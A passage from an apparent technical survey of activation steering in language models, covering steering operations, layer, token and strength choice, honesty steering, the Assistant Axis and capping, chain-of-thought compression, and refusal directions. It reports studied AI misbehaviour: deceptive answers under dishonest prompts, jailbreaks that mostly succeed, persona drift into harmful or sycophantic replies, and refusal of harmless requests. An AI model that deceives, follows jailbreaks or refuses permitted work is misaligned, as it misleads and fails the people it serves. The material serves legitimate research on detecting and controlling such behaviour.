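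Successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't establish that the model itself uses that direction. Subramani and colleagues showed this with random strings, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues the same point. A developer can still steer with such a direction, provided they test directly whether it controls the behaviour.

### Four operations on a reading

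The verbosity example from the previous section shows what a developer can do with a direction that works. The unit direction was u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Wordy answers had an average reading of 6.4, terse ones 1.4, and the cut-off was 3.9. The activation x = (2, 3, 2) had a reading of 2.8. The table shows four ways to change this activation, and what each would do to one that already had a reading of 7.0.

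| Operation | Formula | Change to x | New activation | 2.8 becomes | 7.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed amount, α = 2 | x + αu | +2u | (3.2, 3, 3.6) | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Remove the component | x − (x · u)u | −2.8u | (0.32, 3, −0.24) | 0 | 0 |
| Set a target, t = 6.4 | x + (t − x · u)u | +3.6u | (4.16, 3, 4.88) | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Enforce a minimum, m = 3.9 | x + max(0, m − x · u)u | +1.1u | (2.66, 3, 2.88) | 3.9 | 7.0 |

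Adding a fixed amount suits a developer who wants a general shift in either direction and only one number to tune. It preserves the differences between activations, but it also pushes activations that already show plenty of the trait. The activation at 7.0 moves to 9.0, well beyond the average wordy answer.

Removing the component is useful for suppressing a trait or testing whether a behaviour depends on the direction. There is no strength to tune, but the method assumes that a reading of zero means the trait is absent. That assumption fails in this example because terse answers average 1.4. A developer who wants ordinary terse answers would do better to set 1.4 as the target. Later layers may also add the component back, and the developer would then have to remove it there too.

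A target fixes the reading at the same value for every input, which makes the intervention predictable but removes real differences between activations. A minimum changes the activation only when the reading is too low, so it works well as a safeguard. A maximum limits an unwanted trait in the same way. Researchers have used a minimum to keep models near their usual assistant character.

Strengths are comparable only if the vectors have the same length. In this example, the original difference of means was (3, 0, 4), which is 5u. Adding it at strength 1 moves the reading by 5, while adding u at strength 1 moves it by 1.

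In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Sheta compared several interventions on the Big Five traits in small Llama models. Only activation addition reliably both raised and lowered all five traits. Steering with probe directions and removing the component gave partial control at best. Removal was limited partly because it always sets the component to zero, so it can't push a trait both ways. The weak results for probes are consistent with Shafran and Geva's finding that differences of means had about 26 per cent more capacity than probe directions.

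Agreeableness and extraversion responded best, while neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. This is slightly at odds with the claim of reliable control over all five traits; presumably neuroticism moved the right way but not far. *The Steerable Self*, an abstract on closely related experiments, reports that activation addition at the best layer raised judge scores by about 25 per cent on average. A larger model is not necessarily easier to steer. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found directions in Llama 3.3 70B that predicted Big Five scores well, but other context in the prompt could easily override steering along them.

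### Steering only the activations that need it

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed addition with two methods that first check the reading. In each of its 50 training scenarios, a system prompt gave the model a role and described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A user affected by the mistake then asked about it. The honest and dishonest versions of each prompt differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

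From the model's answers they trained a logistic probe, which provided both a direction and a cut-off m. Their target method acts only on activations with readings below m and moves them to a chosen point on the honest side. Their mirror method also acts only below m, but reflects the reading to the other side of the cut-off:

x ← x + 2α(m − x · u)u, if x · u < m.

With α = 1 and the cut-off of 3.9 from the verbosity example, a reading of 2.8 becomes 5.0, one of 3.8 becomes 4.0, and one of 7.0 stays at 7.0. The correction is small for activations only slightly on the wrong side of the cut-off.

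The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 112 new scenarios with a system prompt that told it to be dishonest. A judge model scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Honesty, steering all tokens | Coherence, steering all tokens | Honesty, steering generated tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest prompt, fixed addition | 75 | 89 | 38 |
| Dishonest prompt, target method | 77 | 87 | 42 |
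| Dishonest prompt, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 42 |

Without steering, the model scored 24 for honesty under the dishonest prompt and 93 under the honest one. All three methods recovered much of the difference, and fixed addition was about as good at this as the target method. The selective methods did less damage elsewhere. They produced less repetition in long conversations and better tolerated small changes in layer and strength. Fixed addition lowered scores on all three general ability benchmarks, while the mirror method preserved ability best.

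The target method did harm Llama's ability when steering it towards honesty. Activations from ordinary benchmark questions had readings near or below the cut-off, so the method moved them as if they were dishonest. The researchers had placed the cut-off between honest and deceptive answers, which is a poor guide to where neutral text will fall. A developer using a detector this way should first run it on plenty of ordinary requests.

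The honesty direction also worked on problems very different from the training scenarios. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know, the target method raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5 per cent. When the researchers steered only the impostors in the deception game Among Us, the target method raised the other players' win rate from 49 to 95 per cent. This is weaker evidence of honesty, because impostors would also lose more often if they played badly.

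Herbster and colleagues then applied the same direction to a version of Llama made less honest by further training on risky financial data. Its MASK score rose from 46.2 to 79.4 per cent, although the direction came from the model before that training. This suggests that a direction can still work after at least some later changes to the weights.

### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually steer at the middle layers, and the evidence broadly supports this choice. In early layers, the direction that best promotes a concept varies so much between texts that no single vector works for all of them. Shafran and Geva computed the most effective direction for the same concept in different texts and found that these directions were almost at right angles in early layers. The directions became more alike in later layers, but for most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. In the last layers,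 little computation remains to turn the steering vector into a coherent change of behaviour.

Herbster and colleagues searched all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and got the best results near layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion, about a third of the way through. The best layers differed in Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers suggest that a developer can limit the search to the middle of the model and use a small test set, because the differences between layers are large.

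Measuring the model before steering may narrow the search further. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes, roughly, checking how well the model's output step can decode a concept directly from a given layer. Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts, the measure's peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. However, those effects were changes in token probabilities, and a trait expressed over several paragraphs may behave differently.

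### Choosing the token positions

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out that a vector added to one token also affects the later tokens that attend to it, much as an added prompt does. A developer can therefore add the vector to the user's prompt, only to the prompt's last token, to the tokens the model generates, or to all of them.

Steering at an earlier token can work better than steering at the last one. Shafran and Geva took the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and added a vector for green at different tokens. The last token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but the vector was much better aligned at the word "green". They estimated that steering there would have 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of the next word being "green" as steering at the last token.

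Yap found the strongest dependence on which tokens are steered. Adding an autonomy vector to all tokens at strength 2 raised the number of actions other than asking the user from 0.30 to 2.10 per task. The same vector had no significant effect when added only during generation. Yap concludes that the model decides whether to ask or act while it processes the prompt, and that its recurrent layers, which carry a running summary forward, then preserve the decision.

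This may be right for that model, but it isn't a general rule. Steering only the generated tokens raised Llama's honesty from 24 to about 40 in Herbster and colleagues' experiment, and Panickssery and colleagues successfully steered Llama 2 on the tokens after the user's prompt. Yap's result may also have a simpler explanation. The model predicts its first generated token from the last token of the prompt, which steering during generation doesn't change, and the first few tokens may determine whether an agent asks or acts. A developer should try steering the prompt too before concluding that a vector doesn't work.

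A developer who changes which tokens are steered needs to choose the steering strength again. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used maximum strengths of 80 for a Llama model when steering only the last prompt token, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 3 for all tokens. A strength that is reasonable for one token could ruin the output if the developer applied it to every token.

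### Choosing the strength

The usual search sets a minimum acceptable coherence and raises the strength until the answers fall below it. Herbster and colleagues required at least 90 per cent of the model's coherence under the honest prompt, then picked the setting with the highest trait score. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates and searching only below it. One sign of degeneration is that the model writes much the same thing whatever the prompt.

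*Steer Like the LLM* automates the search by repeatedly halving a range of strengths. It starts with 0 to 10 and tests 5. If coherence is above the required level, it continues with 5 to 10, and otherwise with 0 to 5. About ten halvings narrow the range to a width of 0.01.

A halving search works only if coherence falls steadily as strength rises. With Yap's tool-use vector, the share of tasks without any tool call rose from 38 to 58 per cent at strength 2, then dropped to 26 per cent at strength 3. A search that rejected strength 2 would never have reached 3. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) takes a safer approach by testing a few widely spaced strengths before halving the most promising range.

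Steering strengths do not carry over between models or traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried values up to 5,000 for a Gemma model but up to 500 for a Qwen model, whose activations were smaller at the chosen layer. It chose each strength on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Yap's autonomy vector still worked at strength 3, but adding the deference vector to all tokens at that strength stopped the model from calling any tools.

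Copying a strength from earlier work can also make a method look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared their features with a difference of means, which they applied at a strength of 2, taken from the original study of a different model. For neuroticism, the difference of means raised the share of neurotic choices from 21 to 93 per cent of usable answers, but only 14 per cent of answers were usable. Their own feature reached 44 per cent, with 96 per cent of answers usable. Because the strength was untuned, these results don't rule out steering neuroticism with a difference of means.

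The coherence limit is reliable only if the measure used to set it detects when the model's answers become incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, usually changed by less than 0.5 per cent even when the model's written answers had become incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, wasn't a reliable sign of incoherence either. Developers need to score full answers like those users will receive, and should read some of them.

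### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering reduces coherence because the residual stream combines information about many things. A vector taken from it will include some unrelated information, which steering amplifies along with the trait. They looked instead for the components that write the trait into the stream.

They started with attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for a persona changed sharply after one attention layer and then stayed stable. Within that layer, they computed a difference of means for each head and measured its contribution to the layer's total. In each model, the same three heads contributed most to all six personas tested, including evil, sycophancy and humour.

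When a system prompt specified a persona for Qwen, switching off the strongest heads in this layer and two others sharply reduced the trait, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. This is better evidence than successful steering alone that the model normally uses these heads to produce the trait.

Steering only the three heads also gave a better trade-off between trait and coherence. Izawa and colleagues averaged the highest trait scores that each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this average was 60.7 when they steered the three heads and 17.8 when they steered the residual stream at the end of the layer. They amplified and suppressed each of six personas, and steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

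The three exceptions were making Llama more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after the attention step worked better. The researchers suspect that harmful behaviour depends on more than style. They also found such heads in two larger models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, but spread over several layers, so a developer would have more of them to find.

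## Helpfulness and verbosity

Developers can check a steered model's verbosity by counting words, but they usually need a judge model to measure its helpfulness, and judge models tend to prefer longer answers. A developer who builds a helpfulness direction from a judge's scores can therefore end up with a direction for length.

### When a helpfulness direction is a length direction

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, measured how judged helpfulness changes when a model writes less. They had GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 200 opening messages, half of them practical requests and half everyday chat. They added one-line style instructions, such as "Please be concise in your response." Qwen3-8B then compared each answer with the same model's answer to a neutral prompt and picked the more helpful one. Concise answers won 23.2 per cent of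 the time and answers to a prompt asking for efficiency won 33.8 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Some of that loss may be real, since a short answer can leave out what the user needed. But no users rated the answers, so the judge's bias towards longer answers could account for an unknown part of it.

A small example shows how a preference for long answers can affect a steering direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first rising with helpfulness and the second with length. Helpful answers average (3, 5) when long and (3, 1) when short, while unhelpful ones average (1, 5) and (1, 1). If 80 per cent of the helpful group are long but only 20 per cent of the unhelpful group, the group averages are (3, 4.2) and (1, 1.8). The difference of means is (2, 2.4), so steering with it changes the length number more than the helpfulness number. The answers would get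 longer, the judge would score them higher, and the developer would think the direction worked.

If both groups contain the same mix of lengths, the second number cancels and the difference is (2, 0). The simplest way to match lengths is to collect several answers to each question and keep only pairs, one helpful and one not, with nearly the same word count. Unhelpful answers of a given length are easy to produce because they can be vague, be padded, or answer a slightly different question. Pairing within a question matters because some questions need long answers. Matching is still necessary when averaging activations over an answer's tokens, because a long answer contributes more late tokens, whose activations differ from those of early tokens.

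A developer can also check after steering whether a vector increases helpfulness or just length. One way is to set the same word limit for steered and unsteered answers. If the gain in helpfulness disappears, the vector was mostly adding words. Another is to steer with a plain length vector and record how much the judge's helpfulness score rises. A real helpfulness vector should raise the score more.

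Cho and colleagues built a helpfulness vector by contrasting answers to a prompt asking for helpfulness with answers to a neutral prompt, without matching the answers for length. When they told Llama 3 to be efficient, its answers won on helpfulness 29.1 per cent of the time. Adding the vector raised this to 94.1 per cent but lowered the win rate for efficiency from 53.2 to 31.5 per cent. Longer answers would produce both changes, but so would some other differences, such as more offers of further help. Only a comparison at equal length could distinguish these explanations.

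### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a language model to play one character, a helpful Assistant, although its earlier training on ordinary text lets it imitate many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model is from the Assistant character.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, and five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions under every prompt, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role for each model. A judge model labelled each answer as full role-play, partial role-play or none. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers' tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave up to two vectors per role. They kept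 a role only if at least ten of its answers had one of those labels. This left between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

The first principal component of these vectors was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were towards the other. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the models' default answers were 0.03 from the evaluators' end. On the other leading components, they were at least 0.27 from either end.

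The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means:

axis = (average activation in default answers) − (average of all full role-play vectors).

The difference of means had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of every model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of means to anyone repeating the work, because the first component in another model may represent something else.

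Steering along the axis changed how readily the models gave up their identity. Pushed away from the Assistant end, Qwen, playing an economist, stopped calling itself a language model and said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, poetic style. Pushing towards the Assistant end made the models harder to misuse. The researchers tested this with 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, in this case by giving it a character willing to do harm. Without steering, 65 to 89 per cent of them succeeded, depending on the model. Steering reduced this significantly, and in most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

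#### What made the models drift

Models also left the Assistant end when no one was trying to push them. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. Readings stayed in the Assistant's range during the coding and writing conversations. They fell steadily in the therapy-like and philosophical ones, for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

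A regression on a numerical summary of the latest user message alone explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. Bounded tasks, technical questions and requests for edits kept the model near the Assistant end. It moved away from that end when users made emotional disclosures, demanded that it reflect on its own processes or asked for writing in a particular voice.

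Drift matters because it can make harmful answers more likely. The researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful (r between 0.39 and 0.52). The role also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

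#### Keeping activations within a range

To stop the drift, the researchers kept the model's reading along the axis from falling below a minimum, which they call activation capping. To set the minimum, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of readings from 912,000 answers, some by the default Assistant and some in other roles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer did too little, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

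Harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent (roughly 50 in Anthropic's own summary of the study). Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some settings raised them slightly. This is a good result for such a simple intervention. However, the researchers appear to have chosen the layers and the percentile using the same tests on which they report the outcome, which usually makes results look better than they would on new tests. Also, at least 65 per cent of the jailbreaks worked before the intervention, so over a quarter still work after a 60 per cent reduction.

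Capping also improved some long conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model hedged. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised serious distress in the messages. The researchers replayed the same user messages to both versions, so these cases don't show how a user would have reacted to the better answers.

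#### Helpfulness or a professional manner?

Experiments on base models, which have had no training as assistants, give some support for calling the Assistant Axis a helpfulness direction. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the trained versions of these models and added it to the base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often mentioned supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and traits such as friendly, kind and helpful. They mentioned spiritual and religious purposes less often. The axis therefore seems to draw on human characters that the models had already learned from ordinary text.

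Nobody scored answers for helpfulness when computing the axis. It contrasts answers a model gives as itself with answers it gives while playing someone else, and these differ in many ways, including tone, claims to be human, and probably length. Several results also fit a professional manner better than helpfulness. Examiners and evaluators are near the Assistant end, though neither is especially helpful, while an angel, a helpful figure, is far from it. Requests for rough, ironic writing move a model away from the Assistant end, even though fulfilling them is helpful. Steering toward the Assistant end also made Llama's base model describe itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded, a change few people would want in a helper.

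Base models steered along the axis talk about being therapists, but trained models drift away from the Assistant end when a user needs emotional support. In the therapy conversations that went wrong, the models stopped acting like therapists and became devoted companions. They lost professional distance but presumably still seemed helpful to the simulated user.

An experiment could test whether the axis measures helpfulness or closeness to the model's usual character by having the model answer the same questions, at the same length, as a helpful pirate, an unhelpful pirate, a helpful consultant and an unhelpful consultant. If the axis measures helpfulness, the helpful pirate should score higher than the unhelpful consultant, but existing results suggest the opposite. A developer can use the axis to detect that a model has left its usual character, but a high score does not mean that an answer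 was helpful.

### Steering the length and format of answers

Early work on steering length treated it as an instruction to follow. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) paired each request with a copy that added an instruction, such as to answer in at most three sentences or in the JSON data format. They then took the difference between the mean activations with and without the instruction, at the last token of the prompt, as the steering direction. For format, they adjusted the activation along this direction to match its average on prompts that contained the instruction, because an answer either is valid JSON or isn't. For length, which is a matter of degree, they tried a range of steering strengths.

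The researchers report that steering made small models from the Phi-3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families better at following length limits and format requirements. Without a written instruction, the models met the format requirement by accident about 10 per cent of the time, and steering raised this to about 30 per cent. With the instruction but no steering, they met it 60 to 90 per cent of the time. Adding steering to the instruction helped noticeably in two of the four models. For ordinary formatting, then, prompting works better than steering, which is at most a supplement.

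*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compared the most active sparse autoencoder features with and without a request for one, two or three sentences, and found some that ranked in the top five only with the request. These features could help control length, but they could equally just reflect that the user has mentioned it.

*Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), which controls length without steering, reports that prompts for brevity shorten answers inconsistently across models, and that cutting a model off partway can break sentences. Its method, which combines prompts with cutoffs and adds safeguards on when to stop, saved 62 per cent of tokens on programming questions and 48 per cent on science questions. In elementary mathematics, where answers were already short, a fixed word budget sometimes made them slightly longer. A steering vector of fixed strength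 has the same problem, because the amount of unnecessary text varies with the question.

#### Conciseness and apparent expertise

Shorter answers can also make a model seem less competent. In Cho and colleagues' comparisons, answers prompted for conciseness were judged more expert only 25.6 per cent of the time. Prompts for efficiency also shortened answers, but those answers won on expertise 37.8 per cent of the time, so the wording of the request matters as well as the length.

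The researchers used a prompt to make the model concise, so the result doesn't show directly what a conciseness vector would do. They used steering to try to restore the lost expertise. With Llama 3 told to be concise, adding an expertise vector raised the win rate for expertise from 28.1 to 66.0 per cent but lowered the win rate for conciseness from 81.2 to 36.7 per cent, so the judge usually found the steered answers less concise than neutral ones. Asking for both styles in the prompt did better on both measures, with 70.9 per cent for expertise and 48.2 per cent for conciseness, though those answers also lost their brevity.

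All of these figures come from one small judge model, which was also one of the three models writing the answers. In a later version of the study, the researchers gave the answers to each message the same target length and used a larger judge. Side effects of style remained, so length doesn't explain all of them. For example, Gemma 4 31B, told to be friendly in everyday chat, won on professionalism only 16 per cent of the time. Fixing the length can't settle the question for conciseness, because a user who asks for conciseness wants shorter answers. Settling it would take ratings from people who know the subject and can tell a brief expert answer from a thin one.

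### Shortening written reasoning

Most recent work on verbosity concerns reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. The chain can run to thousands of tokens, and each one adds time and expense. Reasoning models are also convenient for studying the side effects of steering, because researchers can count the tokens saved and mark the final answers right or wrong without a judge.

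Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, built a steering direction from 50 mathematics questions. For each question, they paired the model's own verbose reasoning with a concise example, mostly equations, written by GPT-4o. They took the difference between the mean activations of the two sets at the last token and added it at every token as the model reasoned. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, this reduced a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's output from 3,984 tokens per problem to 1,543. Accuracy rose from 88.8 to 89.0 per cent, a difference of one question.

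Each pair differed in author as well as length, so the direction could partly represent GPT-4o's style. This hardly matters for saving tokens, but it would if the developer wanted to use the direction to detect verbosity. The researchers also took their 50 examples from the same benchmarks they tested on. However, a vector from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, worked almost as well on MATH-500 as one from MATH-500 itself, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The direction therefore seems fairly general, at least within mathematics.

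Azizi and colleagues chose the strength with a formula instead of a search. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are identical. Suppose that moving one unit along the vector changes the model's next-token scores by an amount a. For small steps, a push of strength γ then causes a divergence of at most ¼γ²a², and keeping this within a budget ε requires

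γ ≤ 2√ε / a.

With the budget of 0.001 and an a of 0.2, the limit would be about 0.32. The full formula lowers it somewhat to allow for curvature. In a sweep of strengths on one model, the formula gave a value close to the point where accuracy began to drop. But the formula limits the change at only one token, and small changes add up over thousands of tokens, so a developer still has to check the finished answers.

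Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *ThinkEdit* that steering towards shorter reasoning reduced accuracy in all three DeepSeek models they tried. They derived the steering direction by comparing a model's reasoning chains of more than 1,000 tokens with its chains of under 100, all on GSM8K problems. Steering towards longer reasoning helped the two larger models on GSM8K but hurt the smallest, and it had no clear benefit on harder problems.

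The two results probably differ because the studies used different steering directions. Azizi and colleagues' concise examples contained every step in fewer words, whereas Sun and colleagues' short chains, at under 100 tokens, may have skipped steps. Sun and colleagues' long and short chains also came from different problems, so their direction may partly reflect how hard a problem looks.

A second experiment in *ThinkEdit* supports the idea that the paper's reasoning-length direction represents more than length. The researchers identified the 2 per cent of attention heads whose output pushed most strongly towards short reasoning and edited their weights to remove that effect. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.3 to 89.0 per cent. The average length of its shortest 5 per cent of answers rose from 73 to 93 tokens, and their accuracy rose from 88.9 to 97.1 per cent.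 Twenty extra tokens seem too few to explain that gain unless they restored a step the model had been leaving out.

#### Telling a model to stop, or to stop doubting

In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) tried to shorten a model's reasoning by using the moment when it settles on its answer. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the probability of the right answer levelled off after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the reasoning ran to about 3,700. They made a steering vector by subtracting activations before that moment from activations after it. Adding the vector at layer 18 made reasoning 31 per cent shorter, but accuracy fell from 72 to about 56 per cent. The vector separates late reasoning from early reasoning, so it pushes the model to finish whether or not it is ready to answer. When they trained the effect into the weights so that it began only once the model could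 answer correctly, reasoning was about 24 per cent shorter and accuracy changed little.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) targeted the doubts that reasoning models express with words such as "Wait". The method uses a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from that description. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to question its work. The description of the activation at each point ended with a prediction of what came next, which Vitenko replaced with a prediction that the solution would simply continue. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. Vitenko then applied it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

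A test of single edits suggests that the vectors have the effects their text describes. At points just before a "Wait", the unedited model opened its next paragraph with doubt 96.5 per cent of the time. One weak edit towards continuing lowered this to 74.2 per cent, while a random vector of the same length lowered it to 94.1 per cent.

On the full GSM8K test, the averaged vector reduced token use by 45.8 per cent and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. A prompt asking the model to solve problems concisely reduced token use by 34.9 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. The vector also saved more tokens than the prompt on MATH-500, but it lost more accuracy than either the prompt or a difference of means built without the descriptions. Whether steering is better than the prompt therefore depends on how much a wrong answer matters.

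| Steering method | Model | Problems | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 50% | 0.0 |
| Azizi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 61% | +0.2 |
| Azizi and colleagues | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 51% | +0.4 |
| Jayabahu and Adeleke, before training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 problems | 31% | about −16 |
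| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 46% | −0.8 |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 31% | −3.1 |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B | Competitions | 14% | −7.0 |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Competitions | 23% | −5.6 |

#### Checks that a model needs

The losses grow with difficulty. On MATH-500, Vitenko's vector did not lower scores on the easiest of five levels, but it lowered them by 8.2 points on the hardest. On 128 competition problems, it lowered scores by between 3.2 and 7.0 points in four models of very different sizes, so using a larger model did not prevent the loss. The smallest model also switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its attempts.

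One likely reason is that many of these methods treat checking as verbosity. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes a common recipe in which researchers label steps that reflect or change approach as verbose and steps that calculate as concise, then subtract one group's average from the other's. A model steered this way will check less on every problem, including those where it has made a mistake. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) similarly objects that any fixed push away from overthinking can make a model think too little.

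Researchers do not yet know how much checking is worth keeping. Jayabahu and Adeleke found that continuing to reason past the best stopping point turned a right answer wrong in 21.0 per cent of problems and corrected a wrong one in only 5.1 per cent. But picking that point requires knowing the correct answer. Vitenko used a rule that a developer could apply in practice, stopping once four trial answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer scored 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue reasoning. Steering from the same point cut the remaining reasoning by 75 per cent with no clear loss, though the margin of error was about three points either way.

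The obvious improvement is to steer only past the useless checks. Vitenko trained a probe that predicted whether a coming check would correct a wrong answer, with an AUC of 0.84, but two attempts at selective steering did not improve the trade-off. Adjusting the steering strength to each question might be easier. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models set the activations that control reasoning length after reading the question and before starting to answer. A developer could in principle use those activations to identify hard problems and avoid steering on them.

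The evidence supports steering a model to be less verbose on easy, repetitive work where a developer can measure the accuracy lost, but steering should outperform a prompt that asks for concise answers. The evidence does not support steering towards brevity at a fixed strength on problems that are hard for the model. Helpfulness is less settled. Capping activations along the Assistant Axis makes a model less likely to abandon its usual character and do harm, which is useful, but a direction for helpfulness would still have to raise the ratings of answers without making them longer.

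## Caution: refusing, hedging and avoiding risk

"More cautious" could mean at least four things about a model: that it declines more requests, expresses uncertainty more often, adds more warnings, or prefers the safer of two options. Each behaviour needs its own test prompt.

| Behaviour | Test prompt | Less cautious answer | More cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | Can you tell me how to kill the lights in my room? | Explains how to find the switch | Refuses, because killing is violent |
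| Expressing uncertainty | What is the 29th largest city in England? | "Bournemouth" | "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" |
| Adding warnings | How do I cut off the head of a fish? | Gives the steps | Warns about the harm to the fish |
| Preferring the safer option | Would you rather have $5 or a 5 per cent chance of $100? | Takes the gamble | Takes the $5 |

Refusing, hedging and avoiding risk don't have to occur together. A model can refuse without expressing doubt, and it can choose a guaranteed $5 over a gamble without warning about gambling. Some of these behaviours may make others less likely, since a model that can add a warning has less reason to refuse.

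Suppose the four behaviours have directions of equal length at right angles to one another, and a developer builds a contrast set that mixes them equally. The difference of means then has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each direction. To change one behaviour as much as its own vector would, the developer has to double the steering strength, which also changes the other three by the same amount.

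### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction governed much of the refusal behaviour of chat models of the time. This direction could plausibly also have represented how harmful a request was.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. The informative cases were those where the model wrongly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, activations for these cases grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. A model can therefore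 refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers used another test to distinguish their effects. They described a request and asked the model whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change such answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left them at "No".

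The second half of that result is weaker than the first, because a vector that promotes refusal words would also produce "No". When a reader of the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" is an answer and not a refusal, the researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal. An example in their slides fits this explanation. Asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, the model answered "Certainly", but with the refusal direction added it answered "No", which made its judgement look less cautious.

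The harmfulness reading is useful for detecting harmful requests. On those that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safety training, it was 75 per cent accurate, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did, so a developer should include every relevant category in the contrast set. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions can be separated, and fine-tunes models to link them more closely.

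### Different reasons for refusing

More than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies groups of up to five such directions at right angles to each other, which the paper calls cones. Combining the directions in a cone with any positive weights gives another direction that controls refusal.

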